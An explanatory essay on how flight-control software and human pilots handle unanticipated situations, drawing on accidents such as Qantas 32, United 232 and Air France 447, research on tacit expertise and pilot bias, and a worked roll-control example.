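# Unanticipated situations: adaptive control, robust control and human judgement compared

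## What an unanticipated situation is and what handling it takes

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task, such as flying an aircraft or steering a boat, without a person directing each movement. Its designers prepare it for the conditions they expect. An unanticipated situation is a condition that nothing in the design, training data or procedures specifically covers. People have usually relied on a skilled operator to handle such situations, and several branches of engineering now try to build some of that operator's ability into the machine.

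Aircraft damage gives the clearest cases. On 4 November 2010 Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board, was climbing through 7,000 feet out of Singapore when a turbine disc in one of its four engines broke from its shaft and burst. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), the fragments tore through the left wing and the belly and damaged about 650 wires. An aircraft rolls (dips one wing and raises the other) mainly by using its ailerons, which are hinged surfaces at the back of the wings. Spoilers, which are panels that rise from the top of a wing to reduce its lift, help it roll. About ten minutes after the burst, flight 32 had lost the use of three of its six ailerons and seven of its sixteen spoilers.

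On flight 32, the autopilot and the crew together saved the aircraft. The autopilot kept working, and the captain let it fly while the crew spent about 50 minutes on the first run of warnings and procedures. He switched it off to try the controls by hand, then switched it on again. During the approach it disconnected itself twice, the second time at about 800 feet, and he flew the rest manually. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, and nobody reported an injury.

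Software has done something similar without a pilot. In April 2007, Athena Technologies flew a subscale unmanned F/A-18, a small jet-powered copy of the fighter, and ejected one of its ailerons in flight. Aviation Today's *UAV Adapts to Battle Damage* (2007) reports that the control software detected the damage, adapted to it and landed the aircraft. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored the flight. A DARPA release (2008) describes a harder trial a year later, in which a subscale F/A-18 recovered after losing most of its right wing. The people who planned these flights also chose the damage, so the flights were a less severe test of handling unanticipated situations than the events over Batam Island.

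### Gusts, damage, false readings and changed goals

A gust is a disturbance, meaning that it pushes the aircraft from outside without changing the aircraft itself. Once the gust has passed, a given movement of the ailerons produces the same roll as before. Flight 32 faced little disturbance of this kind, as surface winds at the airport were between 3 and 6 knots.

Damage, by contrast, changes the plant, which is control engineers' term for the system being controlled. Here the plant is the aircraft as it responds to its control surfaces. If half the ailerons are gone, the same command produces a different roll until someone repairs the wing.

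A sensor fault leaves the plant alone and corrupts the picture of it. The A380 has two hydraulic systems, Green and Yellow, which move most of the control surfaces. The crew watched the Green system's fluid level fall on their display, and at about the same time the aircraft's monitoring system called for them to disconnect that system's pumps. Investigators later found that no fluid had leaked; the debris had cut the monitoring wires. Both outboard ailerons and five of the seven spoilers became unavailable when the Green system lost pressure, so a good part of the lost roll control seems to have followed from a false reading. (Airbus told the investigators that every message went with an actual condition of the aircraft. A severed wire is presumably such a condition.)

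Damage and false readings can look alike from the cockpit, because both produce readings the crew doesn't expect. When warnings appeared about the Yellow system, on the side of the aircraft away from the burst, the crew wondered whether the monitoring system itself had failed. They called up the engine and hydraulic pages, discussed what they saw, judged a monitoring failure unlikely and went on with the procedures.

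In some situations, the goal itself has to change. Flight 32 had left Singapore for Sydney, and holding that course more skilfully would not have helped, because the crew needed to abandon it. They considered climbing and an immediate return to Singapore, but chose to circle near the airport while they worked out what they had left, and then landed there. An autopilot follows a heading that someone else has chosen, and much of the disagreement about machines and human judgement concerns that choice.

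### Unanticipated by whom?

Designers foresee many failures completely and prepare the response in advance. The burst also disabled the slats, movable surfaces on the front edge of the wing that help the aircraft fly slowly, and the flight-control computers switched at once to a reduced mode that Airbus had designed for such losses. The normal way of lowering the landing gear no longer worked either, so the crew used a published alternative that lets the gear drop under gravity.

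The burst disc itself belongs to a less clear-cut class, in which designers foresee the kind of failure but misjudge its size. Under certification rules, heavy debris should escape from an engine no more than once in 100 million hours of engine operation, but the maker must still assume that it has happened. Regulators' advisory material provides a model for tracing the paths of one large piece of disc, a medium piece and some small pieces, each as a separate scenario, and showing that the chance of catastrophe is low enough. The damage to flight 32 exceeded the parameters of that model.

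Some events are not on any list of anticipated failures. After landing, the crew shut down the engines and most of the cockpit screens went blank. The investigators traced this to a chain of small failures. Debris had cut the power feed from the second engine's generator, but a residual current made the generator appear to be still on line, so the power controller isolated that part of the electrical system. This cut power to a unit that measures airspeed, and its output froze at a value meaning "faster than 50 knots". The electrical system therefore stayed in its in-flight configuration on a parked aircraft, with only one of the two auxiliary generators available to it. Each link makes sense alone, but it is hard to believe that anyone had written down the whole chain beforehand.

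A situation can be unanticipated by the people who have to handle it even when accident reports already describe similar ones. One of the A380's undamaged engines kept running after landing because debris had severed the wiring to every means of shutting it off. The airport's emergency services had no procedure for a runaway engine, and about three hours passed before they stopped it with foam. Yet the Australian Transport Safety Bureau lists four earlier occurrences, from 1982 to 2007, and firefighters in Tahiti had stopped a Boeing 747's engine the same way in 1993.

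Designers are in the same position. Rolls-Royce had considered the failure of the shaft but left out overspeed protection because it believed the engine's own behaviour would keep the turbine from spinning too fast. After the accident it added the protection in software, and for later flights that failure counted as foreseen. For a controller trained on examples, the foreseen situations are those in the training data. If the data include no damaged wings, a damaged wing is unanticipated for that controller, even though any test pilot could have thought of it.

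### Notice, stay in control, learn, decide

Handling an unanticipated situation involves four tasks: noticing that conditions are unfamiliar, keeping the vehicle under control, learning how it now behaves, and deciding what to do or whom to ask. The tasks overlap, and the vehicle must be kept under control throughout. Distinguishing them is still useful because a person or machine can be good at one and poor at another.

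The loss of El Al flight 1862 shows why. In 1992 this Boeing 747 freighter lost both engines from its right wing near Amsterdam. The crew knew at once that something was badly wrong. As Phelan recounts for Flightglobal, they kept the aircraft flying for about eight minutes, then lost control at low speed after extending the devices that give a wing extra lift, and it crashed into an apartment block. In *A Simulation Benchmark for Aircraft Survivability Assessment*, Smaili, Breeman and colleagues call the accident potentially survivable given adequate knowledge of what the damaged aircraft could still do aerodynamically, which is the knowledge the third task produces.

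*MPC fault-tolerant flight control case study* simulated the damaged aircraft under model predictive control, in which a computer repeatedly works out the best next movements by looking ahead with a mathematical model. The simulated aircraft flew down to ground level without entering the condition in which the real one was lost, and the paper comes close to arguing that a good enough controller would have landed the real aircraft. But the simulation assumed that a separate function had already supplied the facts about the damaged controls and the altered aerodynamics. The study is therefore good evidence about staying in control once those facts are known, but it doesn't show much about how a machine would have learned them in the minutes available.

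The crew of flight 32 experimented to find out how their aircraft handled. They made a series of manual handling checks before leaving the holding pattern and repeated them each time they reconfigured the aircraft for landing, so that they would discover any problem while they still had height to spare. Machines can experiment too. *When Your Robot Breaks* (2019) removed all aileron control from a simulated aircraft and found that the aircraft returned to its intended path considerably faster when its controller sought out informative movements than when it did not.

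Engineers have arrived at much the same division of labour. DARPA's Learning Introspective Control (LINC) programme is based on the observation that designers model only the environments they anticipate, and that the operator currently has to handle recovery from anything else. It seeks software that continually compares a vehicle's behaviour with a learned model, determines whether the difference threatens stability, applies a new control law if it does, and informs the operator. These are aims rather than results. They cover noticing, staying in control and learning fairly completely, but leave most of the deciding to the operator, which in the programme's terms may be a person or another machine.

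### Feedback and the three sorts of controller

Nearly all automatic control relies on feedback. The controller measures what the plant (the system being controlled) is doing, compares it with what it should be doing, and uses the difference to correct it. A driver uses feedback when watching the road and correcting the steering. The control law is the rule that turns measurements and commands into movements of the controls, and its gains are the numbers it multiplies them by. A controlled aircraft is stable if the motion caused by a push dies away instead of growing. Its flight envelope is the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres in which it can fly safely, and damage usually shrinks that range.

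How much damage a vehicle can tolerate depends partly on its control law. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) describes tests of small drones with one propeller progressively cut down. Under one flight-control program, a pilot could no longer hold a hover once the damage reached 30%, because the drone kept flying away. Under another, a pilot flew hovering tests with damage of up to 55%. The comparison involved two drones rather than one, which weakens it slightly, but the study attributes the difference primarily to the controller.

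Controllers fall into three broad sorts.

A fixed controller keeps the control law its designers gave it, though that law may include a table of gains for different speeds and altitudes, which is called gain scheduling. Nguyen writes in *Hybrid Adaptive Flight Control with Model Inversion Adaptation* that gain scheduling copes well with disturbances while the aircraft operates as intended, but that engineers trust it less outside the normal flight envelope.

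An adaptive controller changes its own parameters during operation in response to observed errors. *L1 adaptive control* recounts that research on the idea began in the 1950s with autopilots for agile aircraft whose behaviour varied greatly over a wide range of speeds and altitudes.

A learned controller, usually a neural network, gets its control law from training on data or in simulation. Its performance depends on the training distribution, meaning the range of conditions in its training and how often each occurred.

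The categories overlap. A learned controller is fixed in flight if its network stops changing when training ends, but a neural network can also be part of an adaptive controller. Buschbacher and Maliska describe a NASA project that did this in 2006, using a neural network to alter the gains of an NF-15B test aircraft in real time while engineers injected failures through the flight-control system.

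### A worked example: one aircraft, one axis

A very small model is enough to compare these controllers. Let *p* be the aircraft's roll rate in radians per second (a radian is about 57 degrees) and *u* the deflection of the ailerons in radians. The healthy aircraft obeys

dp/dt = −2p + 10u

The left side is the rate at which the roll rate changes. The term −2p is natural damping: air resists the rolling wings, so with the ailerons centred any roll dies out. The term 10u is the effect of the ailerons. Now let *r* be the roll rate that the pilot or autopilot commands, and take the control law

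u = −0.4p + 0.6r

The first part is feedback, since it uses the measured roll rate, and the second passes on the command. Putting the law into the aircraft's equation gives

dp/dt = −2p + 10(−0.4p + 0.6r) = −6p + 6r

The roll rate stops changing when the right side is zero, which happens when p = r. The aircraft settles at exactly the commanded rate.

Suppose the commanded roll rate is 0.5 radians per second and the aircraft starts in level flight with no roll. Initially p is zero, so the law sets the ailerons to 0.3 radians and the roll rate begins to rise at 3 radians per second squared. As p grows, the feedback term reduces the aileron deflection. After half a second the aircraft has reached about 95% of the commanded rate, and it settles with the ailerons at 0.1 radians, which balances the damping.

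The designer made p match r exactly by choosing 0.6, so that the push from the command, 10 × 0.6 = 6, equals the total damping, 2 + 10 × 0.4 = 6. Choosing 0.6 required knowing the 2 and the 10.

Then part of the wing goes. The ailerons keep half their effect, so the 10 becomes 5, and the lopsided wing adds a constant rolling acceleration of 1 radian per second squared:

dp/dt = −2p + 5u + 1

Halving the ailerons' effect is a fairly ordinary test in this field. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) cuts it by 70% in simulation and cites earlier work on a Cessna Citation that cut it by 50%. Nguyen writes uncertain aircraft dynamics as a known part plus an unknown remainder. In the roll example, the known part is still −2p + 10u and the remainder is 1 − 5u. A fixed controller keeps using 0.4 and 0.6, while an adaptive one would revise its numbers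 from the errors it observes. Neither controller can measure the remainder directly, only how the aircraft rolls.

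## The argument that tacit human judgement detects the unfamiliar

Before anyone can adjust to ailerons that have lost half their effect, a person or a machine has to notice that the aircraft no longer behaves as it did. Many pilots believe that people do this better than any machine could. The belief rests on tacit judgement, which is skilled judgement whose grounds the person cannot fully put into words. As an argument it goes like this:

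1. Skilled people notice that conditions are wrong before they can say why.
2. Nobody can write this knowledge down as rules.
3. A machine has only what its designers specified or what its training data sampled.
4. So when something new arises, a person has to be there to notice it.

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) defend something close to this argument in a joint position paper published in December 2025. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* says that people know what to look for, and that experienced pilots find solutions outside an AI system's decision trees. A press summary by de Vos (2026), *AI Must Support, Not Replace*, says more sharply that people can tell when something doesn't look right even if the data seem normal. The position paper states the belief clearly but cites no studies of how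 well pilots do this, and both organisations have an interest in keeping pilots in command.

### Polanyi, Dreyfus and Klein

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. His example was a face, which we can pick out from a thousand others without being able to say how. He thought that we attend *from* details we barely notice *to* the whole they form, as a person feeling their way with a stick attends to the ground and hardly notices the pressure on their palm. Polanyi's claim is more modest than the second premise above. He pointed out that witnesses could convey a good deal of what they knew about a face by choosing from the police's collection of pictures of noses and mouths, although they still couldn't explain how they matched the pictures to their memory.

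Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, a mathematician and engineer, went further in a 1980 report for the US Air Force. They argued that learners start with rules that ignore context (at this speed, do that) and gradually stop relying on them, until as experts they see what the situation calls for. They later drew on an Air Force study of instructors who taught students to scan the instruments in a fixed order. The instructors believed they followed this order themselves, but recordings of their eye movements showed that they didn't, and the researchers could find no rule that they followed instead.

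In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire, about difficult incidents. This approach is typical of his field, which, as Collins explains in *Gary Klein's Sources of Power*, studies experienced people doing realistic tasks rather than novices doing artificial ones. The commanders mostly considered only one option, although Klein's team had expected them to compare two. Klein built the recognition-primed decision model from this finding. In the model, a commander recognises a situation as a familiar type, which brings to mind the cues to watch, a plausible goal, a usual response and some expectations about what will happen next. The commander then imagines carrying out the response and, if it seems to work, acts on it.

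The expectations matter most for noticing that a situation is unfamiliar. Klein's best-known story is of a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what appeared to be a kitchen fire. The room was hotter and the fire quieter than they should have been, and the water had no effect. He felt uneasy and ordered everyone out, and then the floor collapsed. The seat of the fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense, and the mismatches with his expectations came out only when he was interviewed.

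The story is strong anecdotal evidence for the first premise. But it is a recollection, and people tend to remember and retell the occasions when their unease turned out to be justified.

James Burnell, an airline captain, makes this argument for aviation in an interview with Shorrock (2024) for the safety magazine *HindSight*. He holds that pilots make most flight-deck decisions using tacit patterns learned on the job, and that the failures of a complex system are often impossible to imagine in advance. When someone writes a pattern down as a procedure, he says, "you've almost corrupted it", because the written version no longer adapts to its context.

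### What turbulence tells a pilot

Turbulence is a useful test of how much of this knowledge is unwritten, because every pilot encounters it and much of what they know about it seems to come from physical sensation.

| Cue | What an experienced pilot may infer | What written guidance covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bumps and pressure from the seat | How strong the turbulence is, and whether it has an odd rhythm | The US reporting scale grades strength partly by how hard people strain against their seat belts |
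| Sound of the airflow and engines | A change of speed, or hail or ice | Little about sound itself; pilots learn to check the instruments |
| Cloud | Lens-shaped cloud downwind of a ridge suggests waves in the air; towering cloud suggests strong updraughts | Weather manuals name both, with distances to keep from thunderstorms |
| Terrain and wind | Where air will tumble behind a hill | General advice, with local warnings for some airports |
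| Other crews' reports | Where the ride is smoother, allowing for the size of the other aircraft | Standard words for light, moderate, severe and extreme |
| The aircraft's response | Whether the controls still do what they usually do | The same scale separates turbulence in which the aircraft stays under control from turbulence in which it may briefly not |

Written guidance covers most of these cues, but not how to combine them, such as how much weight to give a bump from an unexpected direction when the cloud looks harmless and the crew ahead reported a smooth ride. Combining them is a skill, but a narrower one than the argument implies.

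Other crews' reports can also mislead. Walmsley's doctoral thesis at Massey University, *Flights into Deteriorating Weather Conditions* (2016), cites earlier studies of how airline pilots decide whether to fly through bad weather or around it. What happened to the flights ahead strongly influenced these decisions, particularly near the destination. If a crew gets through by luck, its report can therefore give the crews behind it false reassurance.

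The last inference in the table is the important one for unanticipated situations. A gust and a damaged wing can both drop one side of the aircraft, and the pilot has to tell them apart. In the previous section's example, the damaged aircraft obeyed dp/dt = −2p + 5u + 1, where *p* is the roll rate and *u* the aileron deflection. To stop the roll, the pilot needs 5u + 1 = 0, which means holding the aileron at u = −0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. In ordinary turbulence, the corrections go both ways and average to near zero. A pilot flying by hand could notice the steady push well before working out what it meant.

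This is a good example of tacit noticing, but it also counts against the second premise, because a programmer can write a few lines of code that average the aileron deflection over half a minute and raise an alarm if the average is far from zero. An automatic system may also hide the cue from the pilot by making the steady correction itself, so that the pilot feels nothing wrong until the system runs out of aileron.

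### When the body is wrong

Feel can also mislead. Pilots call the most dangerous form of this error spatial disorientation, and it happens mainly in cloud or darkness, when they cannot see the horizon.

In a well-flown turn, the wings' lift tilts with the aircraft, so the people inside still feel a force straight down through the seat. The upward part of the lift must still support the aircraft's weight, so at a bank angle of φ, the total lift and the force a person feels are both 1/cos φ times normal. At 15 degrees of bank, that is 1.035 times normal, so a person weighing 80 kilograms feels less than 3 kilograms heavier and is unlikely to notice.

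The inner ear senses rotation through fluid in three small curved canals. When the head starts to turn, the fluid lags behind and bends a sensor. In a steady turn the fluid catches up, usually within about twenty seconds, and the feeling of turning fades. If a pilot then levels the wings, the fluid keeps moving and produces a strong feeling of turning the other way. The pilot's natural response is to roll back into the original turn, which now feels like level flight.

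In 1954, Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron at the University of Illinois took 20 pilots with almost no instrument training on flights and blocked their view outside to simulate cloud. All 20 lost control within 8 minutes, the quickest after 20 seconds.

The remedy is a written rule to believe the instruments, which works because it overrides a vivid and confident feeling. The first premise is therefore incomplete. People do notice things before they can say why, but they also "notice" things that aren't there, and the two experiences feel alike.

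### When intuition is reliable

Daniel Kahneman, who had studied the errors of intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied its successes, expected to disagree about when intuition can be trusted. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that the quality of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had a proper chance to learn its regularities, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. They count firefighting and medicine as fairly regular, and forecasting the price of a single share as hopeless. They also warn that a person's subjective experience is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

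The obvious objection to this argument is that nobody has practised a truly new situation, so nobody can have a trustworthy intuition about it.

I think this is too quick, in the impersonal sense that one step is missing.

Noticing that a flight is abnormal takes long practice with normal flights, which airline pilots have. Klein's lieutenant had never stood over a hidden basement fire, but he knew how kitchen fires behave. Kahneman and Klein treat the ability to recognise a case as anomalous as a mark of real expertise. The argument is weaker for diagnosis than for detection, because the expert has no practised sense of what the anomaly means or what to do about it.

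Even for detection, the usefulness of a pilot's unease depends on how often it is a false alarm, which the stories leave out. Suppose that one flight in 10,000 has a hidden fault, and that a pilot feels uneasy on 90% of those flights and on 1% of healthy ones. In a million flights, the pilot feels uneasy on 90 of the 100 faulty ones and on 9,999 of the healthy ones, so less than 1% of the uneasy feelings occur on a flight with a fault. The feeling is still useful if it prompts the pilot to check the instruments, but it would be a poor reason to shut down an engine.

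Pilots also get worse feedback than their hours of flying would suggest. Wickens and Dehais (2019), in *Expertise in Aviation*, warn that years of experience do not guarantee proficiency, and that experience is often a poor way to learn decision making. They cite a finding that crews go on to land from 97% of unstabilised approaches, those in which the speed, height or descent rate is outside set limits. Most of these landings end well, so crews learn from them that the limits don't matter much.

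### Experiments on pilots' weather judgement

Walmsley and his supervisor Andrew Gilbey tested how pilots judge whether the weather is good enough to keep flying by sight, a judgement that experience ought to improve. They published three experiments as *Cognitive Biases in Visual Pilots' Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2016), and the thesis gives the details.

In the first study, 201 pilots looked at five simulated views from the cockpit of a Cessna 172, a four-seat aircraft. The cloud base was always at 2,500 feet and the visibility 16 kilometres. Before each view, the pilot read a randomly chosen forecast that described conditions either better than those shown or worse by the same amount. The pilots estimated the cloud base at 2,468 feet on average after a good forecast and 1,756 feet after a poor one. Their visibility estimates were 15.5 kilometres after a good forecast and 11.5 after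 a poor one. The 56 pilots with more than 1,000 flying hours were no less affected, and their confidence didn't vary with the forecast.

Psychologists call this anchoring, meaning that an early figure pulls later estimates towards it. Anchoring matters here because forecasts go out of date quickly. Walmsley gives the example of Hamilton Airport in New Zealand, where a forecast one morning in June 2015 predicted a few clouds at 3,000 feet. About an hour later the airport reported much thicker cloud at 200 feet.

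In *Open letter to The Independent*, Perezgonzalez (2016), who co-supervised the thesis, objects to how the newspaper presented it. He argues that half the pilots showed no bias, because estimates after a good forecast were nearly correct. This doesn't follow, since each pilot saw a mixture of good and poor forecasts. He is right, however, that the observed error was on the cautious side and that the weather in the pictures was legal for the flight. The experiment had no group that saw the pictures without a forecast. Pilots may guess low from a flat screen, in which case the good forecast corrected their estimates. The result establishes that the forecast shifted pilots' estimates by about 700 feet, but not that pilots are prone to dangerous optimism.

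In the second experiment, 278 pilots chose which of three statements would best help them decide whether they could safely continue. Two were reassuring (such as "another aircraft got through ten minutes ago") and one was a warning (such as "I will almost certainly end up in cloud"). Over five scenarios, the pilots chose the warning 1.78 times on average, compared with 1.67 expected by chance. Walmsley describes an overwhelming preference for reassuring evidence, but a result so close to chance does not support that claim. Experts might still be expected to do better than chance, but the experienced pilots chose the warning slightly less often than the novices did.

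For the third, 300 pilots judged other people's decisions to fly. All of them saw the same information about each flight, but some also learned that it had landed safely and others that it had gone badly. The pilots judged the decision much more harshly after a bad ending, as Fradera (2016) reports in *Sorry to say, but your pilot's decisions are likely just as irrational*. This result probably weakens the argument most, since people who grade decisions by their outcomes will learn the wrong lesson from a lucky escape. Dolan (2024) describes a later study with a similar finding in *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*. Walmsley tried a simple remedy on 101 pilots, asking them to consider the alternative, but it largely failed.

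A defender of tacit judgement can fairly object that the experiments removed most of the cues through which the skill is supposed to work. The pilots looked at still pictures or text on a screen, with no motion, sound or controls. Walmsley also urged caution in applying a later study to pilots in general, telling PsyPost that its participants mostly flew smaller aircraft and had limited experience. The experiments are good evidence that flying hours don't protect a pilot's visual judgement from suggestion, but they provide little evidence about whether a pilot would feel that a wing was damaged.

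### Skills that nobody can describe, learned from examples

Some of the knowledge that supposedly nobody can write down can be written down with enough effort. In 1993 Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied nurses who could recognise an infection in a premature baby before blood tests detected it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but by taking them through particular cases, the researchers drew out a list of cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature. Burnell's own account also suggests that pilots can put some of their knowledge into words, even if a manual is a bad place for it. He describes training captains who have watched hundreds of colleagues and pass on what works, and he regrets that airlines have closed the crew rooms where pilots used to swap such stories.

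Machine learning is a more serious difficulty for the argument, because it makes writing the rules unnecessary. Programmers cannot spell out the steps of a task that people perform by tacit knowledge, an obstacle to automation that the economist David Autor named "Polanyi's paradox". In a 2014 paper he described two ways around it. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until the task needs less judgement, as they do in a factory, or they can let a machine infer the task from examples. Software now recognises faces, Polanyi's own example of tacit knowledge, although nobody wrote down the rules. In principle, engineers could record skilled pilots in rough air and train a network to respond as they do, without anyone having to explain the skill.

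The argument is therefore much stronger against written rules than against learned systems. ECA and IFALPA do not distinguish between the two. Their remark about decision trees describes software that follows explicit rules. They also complain that an AI system at the limits of the conditions it was designed for may stop responding, or may invent a solution without making this clear to the user. This complaint fits a learned system well, but it concerns the system's training distribution and doesn't depend on tacit knowledge.

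Pilots, like machines, learn from a limited set of examples, which for a pilot is the flights and simulator sessions of one career, plus what colleagues have told them. A machine could learn from the records of thousands of aircraft, so if people have an advantage with the unfamiliar, it must come from what they can do beyond their own examples.

### Reasoning from causes and changing the goal

The best reply on behalf of human judgement starts with people's ability to apply knowledge from other parts of life and reason about causes. It relies less on intuition than the original argument did. A pilot who has never lost the ailerons still knows that an aircraft rolls when one wing produces more lift than the other. The pilot can work out from this, without having seen a closely similar case, that extra thrust on one side will swing that wing forward, give it more lift and so raise it.

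Mohrmann (2026), in *Why we need more showers in the aircraft*, distinguishes sensemaking from recognition. He thinks Klein's model describes clear situations well, where the crew recognises the problem and acts. In ambiguous situations, the crew has to build a new explanation and keep revising it, which he calls sensemaking. He advises assuming at first that a situation is not what it seems, and switching to the standard procedure once it proves ordinary. But he doesn't think pilots can do this automatically. He argues that relying heavily on procedures erodes this ability, and that modern crews often struggle when no procedure fits. He describes his evidence that mindfulness training helps as tentative.

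People can also decide that the task has changed. When both engines failed over New York in 2009, Captain Sullenberger gave up on reaching a runway and landed on the Hudson River. As ECA notes in *Safeguarding Pilot Authority*, American regulations allow a captain to break operational rules when safety requires it. But Wickens and Dehais do not treat the Hudson landing as proof of expertise, since nobody can say whether the crew could repeat it or whether it came from their many hours of flying. It also remains unclear whether a machine could learn to reason in the same way.

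Much of what looks like reasoning about a new situation may be familiarity with similar ones. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, stress that expertise is specific to a domain and depends on accurate feedback there, so a pilot might handle an apparently new failure well because of experience with something like it. Researchers could test this by putting pilots in a moving simulator and independently varying how closely a failure resembles anything in the pilot's records and whether basic knowledge of flight is enough to work out its cause. Pilots who rely on resemblance should do worse when the failure looks unfamiliar, even if its cause is easy to infer. Pilots who reason from causes should still do well in those cases, but worse when the cause is obscure.

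The pilots would press a button as soon as they felt that something was wrong, before trying to explain it. Most of the flights would contain no failure, so that the researchers could count false alarms. The researchers would also repeat some flights with the motion or the sound switched off to find out which cues the feeling came from.

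## How pilots have performed when the aircraft stopped behaving normally

Until somebody runs that experiment, most of the evidence comes from accidents, which investigators can often reconstruct to the second from flight recorders.

### United 232: flying with the engines alone

On 19 July 1989, United Airlines flight 232, a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 with 296 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet when the fan disc of its tail engine burst. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), the burst emptied all three hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. The DC-10 had no manual backup, so the pilots could no longer move those surfaces.

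The aircraft entered a descending turn to the right. The first officer, who was flying, said he couldn't control it. The captain took over and got no response either. He then reduced the left engine's thrust, and the wings began to come level.

This was differential thrust, which means more power on one side than the other. The wing with more thrust swings forward, gains lift and rises. Investigators recorded what the captain did but not how he thought of it. He may have reasoned it out, or he may simply have tried the only controls that still worked.

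The crew asked United's maintenance base in San Francisco for help, but the engineers there had no further instructions. The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator had all considered a total loss of hydraulics too unlikely to need a procedure. A DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger offered to help, and the captain gave him the throttles. He needed both hands, because the aircraft kept turning right and the two engines had to run at different settings. The four men in the cockpit had about 88,000 flying hours between them.

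The pilots could steer, roughly, but they could not choose their speed. The tail surfaces had stuck in one position, and an aircraft in that state keeps returning to a single speed, called its trim speed. If it flies slower than that, it loses lift, descends and picks up speed. It then overshoots the trim speed, gains too much lift and climbs again. Pilots call this slow rise and fall the phugoid, and normally they suppress it without noticing.

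A simplified calculation gives its rhythm. Let *V* be the trim speed, *v* the amount by which the aircraft exceeds it, *w* the rate of climb and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a small excess of speed accelerates the aircraft upwards:

dw/dt = 2gv/V

Climbing turns speed into height:

dv/dt = −gw/V

Together these equations describe an oscillation that repeats every √2·πV/g seconds. At 215 knots (about 111 metres per second), that is 50 seconds, close to the NTSB's figure of about a minute for large jets.

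Small changes of thrust could damp the phugoid if the crew timed them well, but they could take 20 to 40 seconds to have an effect. If a pilot adds power because the aircraft is sinking, and the effect arrives half a cycle later, the aircraft is already climbing and the extra power makes the swing bigger. The instructor therefore had to set the throttles for where the nose would be half a minute later, while also using them to steer.

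The conflict between these two jobs lasted until the landing. Air traffic control had planned for the aircraft to land at Sioux City on a runway almost 9,000 feet long. Left turns were so difficult that the captain settled for a closed 6,600-foot runway ahead. Seconds before touchdown he called for the throttles to be closed, and the instructor said he couldn't, because "that's what's turnin' ya". The aircraft was flying at about 215 knots and sinking at 1,620 feet per minute. Its right wing dropped and struck the ground first, and the aircraft broke up and burned. The crash killed 111 people and another died of injuries a month later, but 184 survived.

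The NTSB then used a DC-10 simulator to find out whether other crews could learn to land an aircraft in this condition. The simulator's aerodynamics matched the flight recorder's data, and airline captains, instructors and test pilots flew it. They could control speed, touchdown point, direction or rate of descent separately, but controlling them all at once was virtually impossible. The investigators concluded that training would not have helped, and that the damaged aircraft was flyable but could not have made a successful landing on a runway.

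The trials are good evidence that the crew did nearly as well as anyone could have with that aircraft. They are weaker evidence of how many other crews would have reached the airport, because the pilots in the simulator presumably knew from the start that they could steer with thrust. The investigators did credit United's training in how a crew shares work and information, a kind of preparation that does not require anyone to have foreseen the emergency.

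Fourteen years later another crew lost all hydraulics and did land on a runway. On 22 November 2003 a missile hit the left wing of an Airbus A300 freighter flying for DHL, soon after it took off from Baghdad. The three men on board taught themselves to steer with the engines, returned to the airport and landed. The aircraft ran off the runway, but all three survived. Their landing shows that a crew can land an airliner on thrust alone, but it doesn't overturn the verdict on the DC-10, which was a different type of aircraft with different damage. Engineers have also written software that can fly some aircraft using only thrust.

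### Air France 447: a sound aircraft and a false reading

The crew of flight 232 knew that their aircraft's dynamics had changed drastically, whereas the crew of Air France flight 447 lost an undamaged aircraft within four and a half minutes.

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority BEA, recounts that the captain had left the cockpit a few minutes before the speed readings failed, and two copilots were at the controls. An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. By 2:10:05 ice crystals had probably blocked them. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected.

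The flight-control computers also switched from their normal control law to a reduced one that no longer prevented the pilot from stalling the aircraft. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The airflow breaks away from the top of the wing, which then loses much of its lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose.

The copilot in the right-hand seat took control. He made large roll corrections and also pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, although about 2.5 degrees had been enough for level flight. After eleven seconds, his colleague announced that they had lost the speeds. The colleague saw that the aircraft was climbing and asked the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose part of the way, and the aircraft kept climbing.

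At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying selected the highest thrust setting and kept pulling back. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. By then all three speed displays agreed again, so the original fault had lasted only about a minute.

The captain returned a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet per minute with its engines close to full power. Within seconds the stall warning, which had sounded for 54 seconds, stopped because the measured speeds had become invalid. When the pilot flying later pushed the nose down, which was the correct action, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft struck the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

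The view from the cockpit had become very misleading by the time the last figures were recorded. The aircraft was descending at 10,912 feet per minute and moving forward at 107 knots. Both speeds are about 55 metres per second, so it was falling at 45 degrees below the horizon, while its nose pointed 16 degrees above it. If wind is ignored, the wings were meeting the air at about 61 degrees.

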